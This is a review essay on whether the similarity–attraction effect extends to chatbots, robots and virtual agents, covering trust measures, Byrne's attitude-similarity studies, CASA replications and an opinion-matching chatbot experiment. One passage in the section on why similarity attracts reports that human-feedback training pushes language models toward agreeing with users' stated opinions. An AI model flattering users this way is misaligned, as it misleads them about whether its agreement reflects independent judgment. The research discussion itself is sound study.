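# Similarity–attraction toward artificial agents: how shared traits, shared groups and humanlike design affect trust

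## The question, the three kinds of cue, and what counts as trust

Similarity–attraction is the tendency of people to like others more the more similar they are, especially in their attitudes. Psychologists first described it between humans. Researchers now ask how far it extends to artificial agents, meaning chatbots, voice assistants, virtual characters and robots that people deal with as partners. Liking an agent is different from trusting it, so researchers also ask whether users who like an agent come to trust it.

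A travel assistant on a phone might share its user's politics, speak with the accent of the user's home region and show a lifelike human face. If the user lets it choose a hotel, any of these features could be the reason, or none of them, since the hotel may just have looked good. The accent is especially hard to classify because it is a trait the user also has, a sign that the speaker comes from the same region, and something that makes a synthetic voice sound more like a person's. Adding the accent changes all three at once, so a researcher who sees trust go up can't tell from that alone which one caused it.

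### Similarity, group and humanlikeness

Similarity is a relation between an agent and a particular user on some trait, such as an opinion or a way of speaking. A chatbot that favours higher fuel taxes is similar to customers who share that opinion and dissimilar to those who don't. An agent and a user who are alike on a named trait have a match, such as an opinion match or a personality match. Actual similarity, which a researcher can measure, can differ from perceived similarity, which is how alike the user feels the two are. A user can overlook a match that exists or sense one that doesn't.

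Group membership means belonging to a category. *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025) describes how people sort themselves into ingroups, to which they belong, and outgroups, to which they do not. Members need not be much alike. Two supporters of the same football club may disagree about everything else, and an experimenter can create a "minimal group" just by giving people an arbitrary label.

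Humanlikeness is the degree to which an agent's look, voice, movement or language resembles a human's. It is a feature of the design, so observers can record some of it with a checklist. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, point to a database that records whether a robot has a nose or eyelashes. Anthropomorphism is the user's response, such as attributing feelings to the robot.

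A robot can be on the user's team without looking human. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) had 81 students compete in teams of two humans and two robots. Some students met NAOs, small humanoids with arms, legs and a face, which greeted them in English. Others met iRobot Creates, low round machines on wheels that beeped. Every robot wore an armband in its team's colour, red or blue. A student could therefore have a beeping Create as a teammate or a talking NAO as an opponent. Seaborn cites an experiment in which all the robots were NAOs and only their assignment to the ingroup or outgroup differed.

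Humanlike characters can also belong to an outgroup. The experiments in *Trust in virtual ingroup or outgroup members relies on perceived self–other overlap* used avatars with ingroup or outgroup faces, which moved either in time with the participant's facial movements or out of time with them. An outgroup avatar that moves in time with the participant still resembles them in one respect.

We can tell the three kinds of cue apart by keeping the agent fixed and changing the user. A chatbot that shares one user's opinions won't match a user with different ones, and a teammate becomes an opponent when the user changes sides, but a humanlike face is the same for every user. The cues still overlap on Seaborn's view, which treats "human" as the broadest category in which most people place themselves, so that a human face already brings an agent a little closer to the user's own group.

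Experiments still mix the cues, sometimes because they are hard to separate. People tend to play up their likeness to members of their own group, which Seaborn calls the accentuation principle, so assigning an agent to the user's team may also raise perceived similarity. Shared politics can mean agreeing about policies or belonging to the same party. Warmth, the impression that someone means well, can also be mixed in with the cues. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) separates social categories from impressions like warmth, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) varied warmth by calling the other player either a "partner" who wanted the best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted the best for itself. A participant could fairly read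 that as information about whose side the player was on.

### Liking, stated trust and reliance

"Trust" is at least as hard to define as the cues. Studies that use the word may have measured how much people liked an agent, how trustworthy they said it was, whether they intended to use it again, or how they responded to its advice.

Liking is the simplest to measure. Fraune had students rate the players on a scale from 1 (dislike) to 7 (like). In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had people in ten countries chat with a chatbot and asked them whether it would make a good friend.

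Stated trust is what a person says on a questionnaire about an agent's trustworthiness. Many researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked how much participants trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. A person could reasonably answer yes to one of these questions and no to the others.

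Longer scales have problems too. The most common questionnaire for trust in AI, a twelve-item scale from 2000, was meant to give a single score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann (2024) tested it on 1,485 people who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work, and found that the answers fell into two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust. Someone may be neither particularly suspicious of a travel assistant nor confident in it, and a single average would not show this.

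Researchers measure intention to use by asking, for example, whether the person would want to interact with the system again. The question is about behaviour, but the person risks nothing by answering.

Reliance is what a person does, such as taking the agent's advice, handing it control or sending it money. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had people play a simple air-traffic-control game with an artificial teammate and counted how often they accepted its recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share in which the user changes an initial answer after seeing the AI's.

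The agreement fraction is a poor tool for studying similarity in particular, because an agent that shares its user's opinions will give the answer the user was going to give anyway. Agreement then goes up without the agent changing the user's mind.

A finer measure comes from advice-taking tasks, which psychologists call judge–advisor tasks. The participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. Suppose the traveller guesses that a room costs £100, the assistant estimates £160, and the traveller settles on £120. The weight of advice is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

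weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (120 − 100) / (160 − 100) ≈ 0.33

Zero means that the traveller ignored the advice, and one means that the traveller adopted it fully. A value of a third is ordinary. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice of advisers whom the experimenters had presented as poor, 37% for neutral advisers and 48% for good ones. The average can mislead, however. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who ignores the adviser seven times in ten and copies it the other three. The formula is also undefined when the adviser's estimate equals the participant's own, because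 the denominator is then zero.

These measures aren't interchangeable. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) describe two experiments on explanations of AI decisions that both set out to study trust. One measured how often people followed the machine, and the other used a survey score. Explanations raised the first and left the second unchanged, but these results don't conflict because the experiments measured different things. Scharowski and colleagues argue that attitudes make behaviour more likely but don't determine it, since workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also matter. A traveller stranded at midnight may book the hotel the assistant suggests while trusting it very little. Love and colleagues cite a study with a conversational bot that found such a large gap between what people said and what they did that its researchers coined the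 term "trust reliance paradox". More reliance also isn't better if it exceeds what the agent's reliability warrants, which is the problem of calibrated trust.

### The trust game

Economists measure reliance with money. In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, one player chooses how much money to send, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. Samson and Zaleskiewicz used a typical version, in which both players start with 10 tokens and the experimenter triples the amount sent.

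If the sender passes on 4 tokens, the receiver gets 12 and holds 22. If the receiver then returns 6, the sender finishes with 6 + 6 = 12 tokens and has gained 2. If it returns nothing, the sender finishes with 6 and has lost 4. Sending everything would raise the pair's total from 20 tokens to 40, but a receiver that cared only about its own tokens would keep all 40. Researchers use the amount sent as their measure of trust because the sender risks losing those tokens if the receiver doesn't return enough.

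Schimmelpfennig and colleagues played the same game with 100 points. A participant who sent *x* and got back *y* ended with (100 − *x*) + *y*. They told participants that nobody knew how the AI would decide and that its goal was to maximise its own points, which explained why a chatbot would want money.

The amount sent in a trust game can reflect generosity as well as trust. *Trust Games and Beyond* explains that a generous sender may pass on tokens without expecting any back, because each token the sender gives up becomes three for the receiver. One remedy is to have the same people also play a dictator game, in which the receiver cannot return anything. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* subtracts what each person gave in the dictator game from what they sent in the trust game, and treats the difference as the part that depends on hope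 of a return. It is unclear how generous people feel towards a chatbot that receives tokens, so the correction seems at least as necessary with agents as with humans.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent also depends on whether the counterpart is simulated. It is therefore safer to compare two agents under identical rules than to compare the sums people send to a chatbot with the standard figures for human pairs. The stakes are often small. A token in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's game was worth one penny, so a participant who trusted completely risked ten pence. A single round measures initial trust, before the partner has done anything to earn it. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* distinguishes this from the trust people form once they have evidence about a partner.

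### Some statistics

Most of the experiments compare group averages and report a standardized difference, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). If people send 5.5 tokens on average to one agent and 5.0 to another, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then *d* = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the two groups overlap almost entirely, and the average person in the higher group sends more than about 58% of the people in the lower group.

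A small study that finds no difference may have missed a modest one. The main experiment of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had about 600 people in each condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.16. Within any one country it had about 100 per condition, enough for the same chance only with a *d* of 0.40 or more.

A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation they have in common. If liking and stated trust correlate at 0.3, they share 9% of their variation, so knowing how much someone likes an agent doesn't help much in predicting how much they trust it.

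In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of the agent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz divided 400 people among eight descriptions of the other player, or roughly 50 each. In a within-subjects design, each person sees every version, so researchers can compare people with themselves and need far fewer participants; Gall and Stanton had 31. However, participants who see a humanlike agent right after a machinelike one may guess what the study is about. Fraune combined the two designs by having each student rate both teammates and opponents but meet only one kind of robot.

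Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. It matters in this field because a single study may record liking, stated trust, intention to use and reliance together. Researchers usually call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With four independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 19%. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote a plan for their main experiment but never formally registered it because of an upload problem, so readers have to rely on their word for its date. They disclosed this and marked their departures from the plan as exploratory.

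Two cues interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, people might send 4 tokens to a machinelike agent on another team, 5 if it has a human face, and 5 if it is on their own team. If they send 6 to an agent with both features, each cue adds one token and there is no interaction. If they send 8, the cues strengthen each other's effects.

The common claim that people trust humanlike ingroup agents more may mean only that both cues help, or it may mean that humanlike design helps most when the agent belongs to the user's group. *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) can separate these two readings because it crossed ingroup and outgroup with humanoid and non-humanoid agents. It did so in two preregistered trust-game studies with 160 participants each, one in a Chinese laboratory and one online in the United States. The evidence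 for the claim is uneven. Fraune crossed the same two cues but measured behaviour by how loud a blast of noise students assigned to each player, which is quite different from taking advice or sending money. Experiments that vary only humanlikeness do not all find that it raises trust.

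## The similarity–attraction principle and the case for extending it to machines

In 1961 the American psychologist Donn Byrne found a way to measure the old idea that birds of a feather flock together. He made up strangers, which let him vary how far a stranger agreed with someone while keeping everything else about the stranger the same.

### Byrne's phantom other

Byrne's student participants first filled in a survey of their attitudes. In a later session, the experimenter showed each of them a survey that another student had supposedly completed. The experimenter had actually forged it to agree with the participant's own answers on a chosen share of the items. The participant read the answers and rated this fictional student, whom psychologists call a phantom other or a bogus stranger.

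Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, had students judge a stranger's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment, and then rate how much they would like the stranger and like working with him or her. The first four ratings disguised the purpose of the form, and only the last two made up the attraction score. Each of those two ran from 1 to 7, so the score ran from 2 to 14, with 8 as the neutral point.

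Later researchers forged the stranger's answers more carefully. Singh, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *On the Importance of Trust in Interpersonal Attraction from Attitude Similarity*, used six-point approval scales on subjects such as divorce, the death penalty and smoking. A similar answer was one step from the participant's own, on the same side of the scale, and a dissimilar answer was three steps away, which always put it on the opposite side. They used only issues on which local students were about evenly split, because people may like a stranger who shares a popular opinion just for seeming normal.

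In 1965 Byrne and his colleague Nelson put together the results of 790 participants and found that a straight line described them:

Y = 5.44X + 6.62

Y is the attraction score and X is the proportion of attitudes that the stranger shares with the participant. If the two agree on 9 of 12 issues, X = 0.75 and Y = 5.44 × 0.75 + 6.62 = 10.70, which is well on the liking side. If they agree on only 3, Y is 7.98, very close to neutral. Each additional shared opinion out of twelve adds about 0.45 points, however many they already share. A stranger who disagrees about everything still scores 6.62, so the students only mildly disliked total opponents.

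Byrne and Clore tested whether the relation would hold when the stranger was presented in more than writing. They gave 120 Texas students a stranger's opinions as a colour film with sound, a tape recording or a written survey. Attraction rose with agreement, and the medium made no significant difference. However, the new line, Y = 6.74X + 5.06, was significantly steeper and lower than the old one. It gives a score of 10.12 for a stranger who shares 9 of 12 opinions and 6.75 for one who shares 3, which is no longer neutral. Byrne and Clore thought the line might have changed because less time passed between filling in the survey and meeting the stranger.

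The linear relationship between similarity and liking held up better than its coefficients did, though Byrne remained fond of them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne*, his former student Ramadhar Singh recalls that Byrne always asked how well the equation fitted each new set of data. But the equation predicts only liking. The students in his experiments never had to depend on the stranger for anything, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have taken the stranger's advice.

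### How large the effect is, and where it weakens

Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction correlated with actual similarity at *r* = 0.47 and with perceived similarity at *r* = 0.39. Actual similarity therefore accounts for 22% of the variation in attraction and perceived similarity for 15%, which is a lot for social psychology.

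The effect of actual similarity varied around the average. It was largest when the two parties never met, as in Byrne's experiments, and significantly smaller once they had interacted. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in every setting, including among friends and couples, whose actual similarity was only weakly related to how much they liked each other.

People who already like someone tend to see more likeness than exists, so a correlation between perceived similarity and attraction does not establish that designing an assistant to seem similar will make people like it. Experimenters can assign only actual similarity, and its effect on attraction is strongest when people have had little or no interaction, the situation least like using the same assistant every day for a year.

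Important opinions also count for more than trivial ones. Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate*, ran four studies with 428 students, who each read about a person with a firm position on a junk food tax or on drug testing for welfare recipients. Students liked the person more when they shared the position (*r* = 0.46). Among students who held their own opinion strongly, for example with confidence or on moral grounds, liking the person predicted wanting to be their friend (*r* = 0.46). Among those who held it weakly, the link was smaller and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.16).

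### Why similarity might attract

Psychologists agree much more on the similarity–attraction effect than on its cause. The cause matters for machines because some proposed mechanisms depend on the partner having feelings, and it isn't clear that a machine can like anyone back.

Byrne thought similarity attracts because agreement is rewarding. People can't check most of their opinions directly, so they look to others for confirmation and enjoy getting it. Psychologists call this consensual validation. A machine could provide it, but only if the user thinks its agreement means something. Users should enjoy a chatbot's agreement about as much as a well-read stranger's if they believe it has weighed the evidence independently, but not if they think it is just repeating their views back to them. They have some reason to think so, since training on human feedback pushes language models towards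 agreeing with the opinions their users state, as Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) note in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*.

Another explanation is that people expect to be liked by those who resemble them, and like them in return. If this were the only reason similarity attracts, similarity should have no effect on a user who is sure that the machine has no feelings. It should matter more to users who attribute feelings to the machine, so humanlike design would increase its effect. But expected liking probably doesn't fully explain the attraction, even between humans. Singh, Goh and colleagues (2015), in *The Similarity and Liking Effects on Interpersonal Attraction*, gave 176 students a fictitious partner with similar or dissimilar attitudes. Some students also saw fake ratings showing that the partner liked or disliked them. Shared attitudes and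 the partner's liking each raised attraction, and their effects added up. If shared attitudes raised attraction only by making students expect to be liked, they should have had no effect on students who had already seen the partner's rating.

Viewers also commonly bond with film and television characters, who can't like them back. Media researchers generally assume that similarity matters to these bonds too. Few of them have measured actual and perceived similarity separately, according to *Parasocial interactions with media characters*.

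People may also treat agreement as evidence of good sense. If I think my own opinions are sensible, I will probably think a stranger who shares them is sensible too, and like the stranger for that. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared this account with Byrne's reward theory using 240 laboratory studies. The proportion of shared attitudes mattered, as did how central those attitudes were and how salient the information was. They judged these results largely consistent with the idea that people draw inferences from agreement.

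This explanation carries over to machines more easily than the others, since a program can be well informed without having feelings, but it carries over only in part. A user might take a chatbot's agreement as a sign of competence but not of decency, because they may think of its opinions as settings. The effect should also fade once the user has better evidence of quality, such as a record of right and wrong answers. An agent that changes its opinions to suit each user may also lose the liking that comes from seeming coherent. *Political coherence and certainty as drivers of interpersonal liking* (2022) reports that people liked political targets more when their views seemed coherent, even after the researchers had accounted for perceived similarity.

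Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *You Validate Me, You Like Me, You're Fun, You Expand Me*, tested four explanations for the link between perceived similarity and attraction. They surveyed 620 people, mostly about a romantic partner and otherwise about a friend, and asked about validation, certainty of being liked, enjoyment of time together, and "self-expansion", meaning the new perspectives and resources that a partner brings. Each of the four accounted for part of the link. Together they explained 31% of the variation in attraction, and certainty of being liked had the largest weight (0.27, against 0.13 for self-expansion). This slightly weakens the case for extending the principle to machines, since being liked is the thing they are least able to offer. But this was a survey at one point in time, and people who adore their partner may well give high ratings on every question.

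### Does difference repel, or attract?

Byrne's linear relation between agreement and attraction is ambiguous. The stranger in his surveys either agreed or disagreed on each issue, so every added agreement also removed a disagreement. Milton Rosenbaum argued in 1986 that only the reduction in disagreement affects attraction. In his view, people assume that strangers are much like themselves, so agreement doesn't increase attraction, while disagreement unpleasantly surprises them and puts them off.

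A strong version of this claim is hard to reconcile with everything above, but a weaker version, in which disagreement matters more than agreement, has decent support. Singh and colleagues (2015) review evidence that people give more weight to negative information than to positive information. They add that people are more likely to pay unequal attention to similar and dissimilar attitudes when their mental resources are limited.

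If Rosenbaum was right, an assistant that keeps its opinions to itself should do as well as one that agrees with its user, and only disagreement should hurt. If Byrne was right, the silent assistant should do worse than the one that agrees. Comparing an agreeing assistant with a disagreeing one can't distinguish these views, so an experiment also needs one that expresses no opinion. Even then, it isn't obvious that people assume a machine is like them by default, as Rosenbaum thought they did with strangers.

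The opposite idea, complementarity, is that people prefer partners whose traits complete their own. For example, a talkative person may get on best with a listener. A more specific version from interpersonal psychology holds that people respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission, so partners should be similar in friendliness and different in how much they take charge. Similarity and complementarity can then both be true, but of different traits, and a study that combines those traits into one measure of "personality match" could find no effect.

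Self-expansion theory, developed by Arthur and Elaine Aron, holds that dissimilar people can offer us more new perspectives but are also more likely to reject us. The Arons therefore expected people to prefer dissimilar partners when they were certain of being liked, as Sprecher and colleagues explain. A chatbot doesn't exactly like its user, but it won't reject them either. If fear of rejection is what leads people to choose similar partners, they might be more open to dissimilar machines than to dissimilar people. Experiments on agents have had mixed results. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) lists several in which users preferred an agent with a personality like their own, and one, by Isbister and Nass, in which they tended to favour the complementary character.

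### The argument for extension

The usual argument that users will trust agents that resemble them has three premises:

1. People apply social rules to machines that show social cues.
2. Liking similar others is one of those rules.
3. People come to trust those they like.

Researchers rarely write it out like this, and the premises are not equally secure.

The best evidence on shared attitudes suggests that people trust a like-minded person first and like them as a result, rather than the other way round. In the first of their 2014 experiments, Singh and colleagues gave 90 students in Singapore a fictitious partner who shared none, half or all of their attitudes. They measured stated trust with questions about the partner's goodwill and how comfortable the student felt, and attraction with questions about wanting to meet and work with the partner. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.64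 but formed distinct clusters. Similarity accounted for 46% of the variation in trust but only 17% of the variation in attraction. Once the researchers allowed for trust, similarity had no remaining direct effect on attraction.

This doesn't prove that trust comes before liking, because every student answered the trust questions first and the experimenters varied similarity but not trust. Still, if trust does come first, an agent that shares its user's opinions might gain their trust even if they don't like it any better.

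Reported attraction is only weakly associated with behaviour. In *A meta-analytic investigation of the relation between interpersonal attraction and enacted behavior*, Montoya, Kershaw and Prosser (2018) pooled 309 effect sizes from 5,422 people and found an association of 0.20 between people's reported attraction to someone and their behaviour toward them. The behaviours included standing close, talking, smiling and making eye contact, which people can do without giving anything up. Handing over money or a decision seems likely to depend even less on liking.

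Correlations shrink quickly along a chain of this kind. If similarity correlates with liking at 0.47, liking correlates with stated trust at 0.64, and similarity affects trust only through liking, then similarity correlates with trust at 0.47 × 0.64 ≈ 0.30. If trust in turn correlates with behaviour at 0.20, similarity correlates with behaviour at about 0.06. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different studies of humans and the results from Singapore suggest that similarity has a more direct route to trust. Still, it would not be surprising to find a solid effect of similarity on liking and none on reliance.

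The idea that people respond to similarity in machines as they do in other people needs direct tests. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a topic with a GPT-5 model and found that users responded better to a model that shared their opinions, but a shared personality had weak effects or none. The similarity–attraction principle may therefore extend to machines more for some kinds of similarity than for others.

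### Computers as social actors

The claim that people apply social rules to machines comes mostly from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon, whose computers-are-social-actors thesis grew out of experiments at Stanford in the 1990s. Nass and his colleagues repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people, and the original findings often held. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, people preferred computers that flattered them and liked a computer better when it praised another computer than when it praised itself. They also thought better of a computer on their own team.

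Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary reason why people respond socially to media. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was another person, so brains evolved to respond to such cues quickly and without reflection. Thirty years of computing, in their view, is far too short to change that. They claimed that age, knowledge and experience make no difference, writing that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media".

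Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to machines without first seeing them as humanlike. They rejected the seemingly more natural view that a cue such as a friendly tone leads users to attribute a mind or feelings to the machine, and that only then do the social rules apply. Anthropomorphism, as they understood it, is a conscious belief, and their participants didn't hold it. Rahman and Desai note that social responses appear even among experienced users who explicitly deny treating machines as human. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked to be left alone with his therapist program ELIZA, even though she knew well that it was a simple program.

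These denials don't settle the question, because a person's considered answer on a questionnaire that computers have no feelings may not describe what happened while they were using one. Reeves and Nass also claim that seeing a machine as human takes effort and fades when people are tired or distracted, which suggests a better test. Distraction should reduce people's social responses to computers if those responses depend on seeing the machine as human, and leave them unchanged if Reeves and Nass are right that they don't.

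The two views also imply different effects of similarity. If social responses are automatic, a shared opinion should help even a text-only agent. If users must first see the agent as humanlike, a shared opinion should have little effect until the agent has a face, a voice or at least a conversational manner. It is hard to test the two views with modern chatbots because their fluent language is already a strong humanlike cue. Later researchers have also narrowed the original claim. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes it as applying only to machines with enough social cues, and only when the user sees the machine as the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's.

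### Do people still treat computers socially?

Until recently nobody had directly repeated the original experiments, perhaps because a theory about evolved brains gave no reason to expect a different answer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the most famous one, on politeness. (CASA is the usual abbreviation of the thesis.)

The experiment is based on a familiar form of politeness, in which people answer more kindly when a teacher asks how the lesson went than when somebody else asks. Nass and colleagues sat each participant at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. The computer then gave a 12-question test, told all participants that they had got 8 right (the same 8 for everyone), and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session, either on that computer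 or on an identical one in another room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

In 1994, students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. The first group was apparently being polite to the machine. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers read as a sign of white lies. When Heyselaar ran the same procedure with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, both groups gave an average of 5.7, and the difference in variation also disappeared.

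Heyselaar's replication is the better experiment. The original had ten people in each group, and its result corresponds to a *d* of about 1.6, which is very large for an effect on politeness. With groups of ten, a difference is significant only if the measured *d* is above about 0.9, so studies this small tend to report either no effect or a very large one. By my calculation, Heyselaar's data are compatible with a true *d* from about −0.4 to 0.3, which allows for a small politeness effect but not one as large as the original.

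Heyselaar raises a good objection to her own result. People now assume that computers share data, so participants in the other room may have thought the first computer would see their answers, and been as polite as those who answered on it. The averages fit this explanation rather well, since both groups in the replication scored about the same as the polite group in 1994. But the averages would also fit if Dutch students in 2022 simply liked the session more than Stanford students did. An experimenter could test the objection by telling participants that the two computers are not connected.

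Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s hardly anyone had seen a computer behave socially, and people may respond socially to technology only while it is new. She cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching diminished after three weeks, and a three-week study of chatbot friendship in which ratings of intimacy and likeability fell with each conversation. She also sorts earlier studies by the age of the technology and finds that the effect appears with new devices but not familiar ones. I find the sorting less convincing because she did it after the results were known, and she counts a text chatbot as familiar in 2003 but the voice assistant Alexa as new much later.

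A follow-up, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, supports a version of the novelty account. It reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but a clear one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and attributes the difference to familiarity. This familiarity more likely comes from growing up with sociable machines than from years of use, because people in their forties have used computers for longer than people in their twenties. The students of 1994 would now be close in age to the older group, so the original finding may have been true only of their generation.

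Experiments with robots raise similar doubts. *One size fits all?* (2026) describes an experiment that adapted a task measuring small considerate choices towards humans to measure them towards robots, and participants were less considerate towards the robots. It cites other games in which people cooperated more with humans than with robots. These results count against the strong claim that people treat machines as they treat people. But the argument about similarity needs only the weaker claim that the same rules apply with less force, and the results are compatible with that.

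Defenders of the thesis reply that desktop computers are the wrong technology to test. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the thesis should hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. These two reasons lead to different predictions. If the effect depends on newness, it should wear off for chatbots too, and may already be wearing off for people who talk to one every day, but if it depends on rich social cues, it should last. A study would have to follow the same users for months to find out.

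A third possibility, described in the paper on social anxiety as a proposed revision of the thesis, is that people who spend a lot of time with machines develop separate "human–media" scripts and use those instead of the ones they learned with humans. Someone might then be sociable with a chatbot in ways they wouldn't be with friends, such as being friendly but never feeling obliged to say goodbye. If so, we can't infer from Byrne's linear relation between similarity and attraction whether similarity belongs in the new script.

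The case for extending similarity–attraction to machines doesn't depend entirely on people applying social rules to computers. Politeness makes sense only towards something with feelings that can be hurt, so we should expect it to disappear once people think of computers as appliances. But people also judge a source by whether it shares their views, even when the source is a newspaper or reference book that they don't see as a social partner. They could judge a chatbot this way for the same reason.

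## Agents that share the user's opinions, values or politics

Byrne based his law of attraction on shared opinions. Opinions are also the easiest trait to give a machine, because a designer only has to write a position into a chatbot's instructions. Eder and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. They varied the chatbot's opinion and personality separately, so they could also compare matching on opinion with matching on personality.

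### A chatbot that takes sides

Each participant filled in a personality questionnaire and rated four statements on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, animals in research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. The statements on space, for example, included claims that exploration is essential for humanity's survival and that it distracts from more urgent priorities. The researchers averaged the four ratings into an opinion score from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

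Participants then discussed the topic with a GPT-5 chat model in a window that looked like ChatGPT. Hidden instructions randomly assigned the model a side and, independently, an extrovert or introvert manner. Participants could move on after three minutes, and the program ended the conversation after five. One extrovert model that favoured limits on hate speech replied to a like-minded participant with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!". An introvert model that opposed such limits warned its participant, more quietly, that someone in authority would decide what counts as hateful.

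Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's competence, warmth and persuasiveness, their satisfaction with it, and their trust in it. For trust, they reported whether they were confident in the chatbot, found it reliable and could trust it. These answers measure stated trust rather than reliance, because participants did not have to act on the chatbot's advice.

People trusted the chatbot more when it took their side. For every point by which participants leaned in favour of the motion, trust on a five-point scale rose by 0.29 points among those who met the chatbot that argued for it and fell by 0.24 among those who met the critical chatbot. Eder and colleagues label these figures *r*, the symbol for a correlation, but they equal the slopes in the regression table, so it is safer to read them as slopes. For a participant who moderately favours the motion (a score of 1), the regression predicts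 trust of 3.66 in the favourable chatbot and 3.18 in the critical one. For a participant most strongly in favour, the gap is one point.

Sharing the user's opinions had a real effect on trust in the chatbot, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The standardized coefficient was 0.22, which is roughly equivalent to a correlation. Multiplying the human correlations between similarity and liking and between liking and trust gives about 0.30, so the effect was a little smaller than human data would suggest. The coefficient for satisfaction, the measure closest to liking, was only 0.16. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern among students in Singapore, for whom shared attitudes affected trust in a partner more than attraction.

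Sharing someone's values might matter more than agreeing with them on one topic. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman found that people trusted agents more when they perceived the agents' values as similar to their own. However, people who already trust an agent may assume it shares their values, just as people overestimate how similar their friends are to them. Eder and colleagues later extended the result to opinions and ruled out this explanation by randomly assigning the side the chatbot took.

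### The same experiment on personality

A match in extroversion went with very slightly less trust (standardized coefficient −0.07). The regression predicts that a moderate introvert will give the extrovert chatbot a trust score of 3.47 and the introvert chatbot 3.17, while a moderate extrovert will give them 3.39 and 3.56. Each group slightly favours the opposite kind of chatbot, as complementarity predicts, but the whole pattern explains less than 1% of the variation in trust.

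Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with a partner that didn't help, whereas extroverts could carry it themselves. This explanation need not involve attraction. They also suggest that people may have come to see an extroverted manner as the default because most assistants already have one.

The instructions may also have changed more than extroversion. On a personality test, the model with extrovert instructions also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded than the other model. Participants found it warmer, too (3.42 against 3.03). Introverts may therefore have been reacting to a colder chatbot rather than a quieter one, although this doesn't explain why extroverts minded less. An AI judge identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations, but how strongly human participants noticed it in a few minutes of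 chat is less certain.

### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Participants trusted the chatbot more when it agreed with them, and rated it more persuasive by about the same margin. But they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. In the regression, a participant who moderately favours the motion moves 0.32 points towards the critical chatbot's position, on a scale with a range of four points, and does not move after talking to the favourable one. A moderate opponent moves 0.38 points towards the favourable chatbot's position, and 0.11 points further against the motion after talking to the critical one.

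This is partly unsurprising, because people who hear their own opinion repeated have little to reconsider. Eder and colleagues add that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees, and that people are poor at telling whether an AI has influenced them. They doubt that participants' opinions were just too extreme to move any further, because only 3% started at the end of the scale.

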